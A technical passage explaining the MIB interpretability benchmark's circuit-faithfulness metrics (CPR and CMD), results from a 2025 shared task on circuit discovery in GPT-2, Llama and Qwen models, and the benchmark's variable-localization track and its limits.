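A method supplies circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's edges, or a score for every edge from which MIB can build them. MIB calculates each circuit's faithfulness with counterfactual activations outside it, then combines the results into two metrics:

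CPR = average faithfulness over all circuit sizes

CMD = average distance between faithfulness and 1 over all circuit sizes

CPR stands for integrated circuit performance ratio, and higher is better. CMD stands for integrated circuit–model distance, and 0 is best. Some invented cases show how they differ:

| Faithfulness | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at every size | 1 | 0 |
| 2 at every size | 2 | 1 |
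| 0.5 over half the range and 1.5 over the rest | 1 | 0.5 |

CPR rewards circuits with a faithfulness above 1, such as those that leave out the negative name movers, so it suits someone who wants the parts that help the model do a task. CMD penalizes a circuit for doing better than the model as well as for doing worse, so it is more useful for explaining what the model does, including its mistakes.

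Both averages weight equal ranges of circuit size equally, so small circuits barely affect them. If every circuit with up to 2% of the edges failed completely and every larger one was perfect, the CMD would still be only about 0.02 to 0.04. In GPT-2 small, 2% is about 640 edges, far more than most people could interpret. Two methods with a CMD of 0.03 could therefore differ greatly at the sizes that matter most to someone interpreting the circuit.

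### Results from the 2025 shared task

Three teams entered eight methods in a 2025 contest based on MIB, and Arad and colleagues reported the results alongside baselines from the original benchmark. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues tested whether combining methods helps. Their hybrid entry averaged the edge scores from three versions of EAP and from edge pruning. Another team's filtered-edge entry dropped edges with unstable signs and controlled the balance of positive and negative edges. The table's InterpBench column gives the AUC for a model with a known circuit.

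| Method | InterpBench AUC (higher is better) | IOI in GPT-2 small, CMD (lower is better) | IOI in GPT-2 small, CPR (higher is better) | Multiple choice in Llama-3.1-8B, CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | – | 0.74 |
| EAP, average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| EAP, counterfactual activations | 0.73 | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.09 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.14 |
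| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 1.82 | 0.13 |
| Hybrid entry | – | 0.03 | 2.43 | – |
| Filtered-edge entry | – | 0.02 | 1.89 | 0.45 |

The random baseline shows that these tasks require a search. A method would get a CMD of about 0.75 if none of its nine circuits reproduced any of the behaviour and faithfulness then rose in a straight line to the full model. On IOI, even a random half of the edges apparently reproduced none of the behaviour.

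The better methods have CMD scores on IOI that are too close to rank. The baselines and the entries may not have been tested on exactly the same questions, which is another reason to ignore gaps of 0.01. Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner and that the best method depends on the metric. It also depends on the task. The filtered-edge entry was among the best on IOI but scored 0.45 on multiple choice in Llama. A third team's method, which scores whole paths through the network, had a CMD of 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small but 0.57 on the same task in Qwen-2.5.

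The hybrid entry's two scores on IOI must come from different circuits, because circuits with an average faithfulness of 2.43, which is 1.43 above perfect, could not also have a CMD of 0.03. A method can therefore score well on both metrics without finding a single circuit that does well on both.

An approximate method can score higher than patching every edge individually. On IOI in Qwen-2.5, EAP-IG, which only estimates the effect of patching, had a CPR of 1.63, compared with 1.21 for patching each edge. Because edges interact, measuring each one more exactly doesn't guarantee a better circuit.

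A method's rank on InterpBench, where the circuit is known, was a poor guide to its rank on these language models. EAP with average activations beat EAP with counterfactual activations on InterpBench but did far worse on IOI in GPT-2 small. This is partly because CMD uses counterfactual activations, which favours methods that use them too. The InterpBench scores also come from one artificial model, and the random score of 0.44, below the expected 0.5, suggests some noise.

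Arad and colleagues did not compare running times, so the contest doesn't show whether combining four methods is worth the extra compute. They kept the leaderboard open for later entries. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, from January 2026, reports MIB results for RelP on Llama-3.1, averaged over three runs. RelP had the best CMD on three tasks and the second best on the other two. The comparison used scores from the original benchmark paper, so it doesn't show whether RelP beats the contest entries.

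### Finding a named variable

MIB's second track, on which SAE latents did poorly, is closer to testing a hypothesis. Researchers first name a variable, such as the continent a city is in, and a method has to find where the model stores it. To grade the method, MIB copies the proposed feature's value from one prompt into another and checks whether the model's output changes as expected. For the continent variable in Llama-3.1, a supervised method called distributed alignment search (DAS) produced the expected change in 75% of cases, averaged over layers, compared with 64% for selecting SAE latents and 53% for swapping the whole activation vector.

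The only team to enter this track added a nonlinear step to DAS, which raised the score to 84%. As Arad and colleagues point out, such methods can be flexible enough to construct a variable that the model doesn't use, so the higher score needs further checks. The track measures how well a method locates a variable the researcher already has in mind, but not whether they chose the right one.

### Safety behaviours and human selection

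Each task in MIB has a known right answer, usually one token long, and a matched counterfactual input that changes that answer. Deception and sycophancy seldom fit this format, and none of MIB's tasks is a safety behaviour. AuditBench includes hidden behaviours, but it tests whether an agent can describe the behaviour, not whether it can find the parts of the model that cause it.

MIB also compares automated methods with one another, not with people choosing candidates. Its rules would allow a hand-picked circuit, because entrants can submit a list of the edges to include. But they would have to submit a circuit for each of the nine sizes, and a good small circuit would have little effect on the scores. The hand-found IOI circuit contains about 3% of GPT-2 small's edges, and sizes above 5% make up 95% of the range that MIB averages over. A fair comparison would give people and scans the same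 number of causal tests on a new behaviour, then score their circuits at the same small size on prompts that neither had used.
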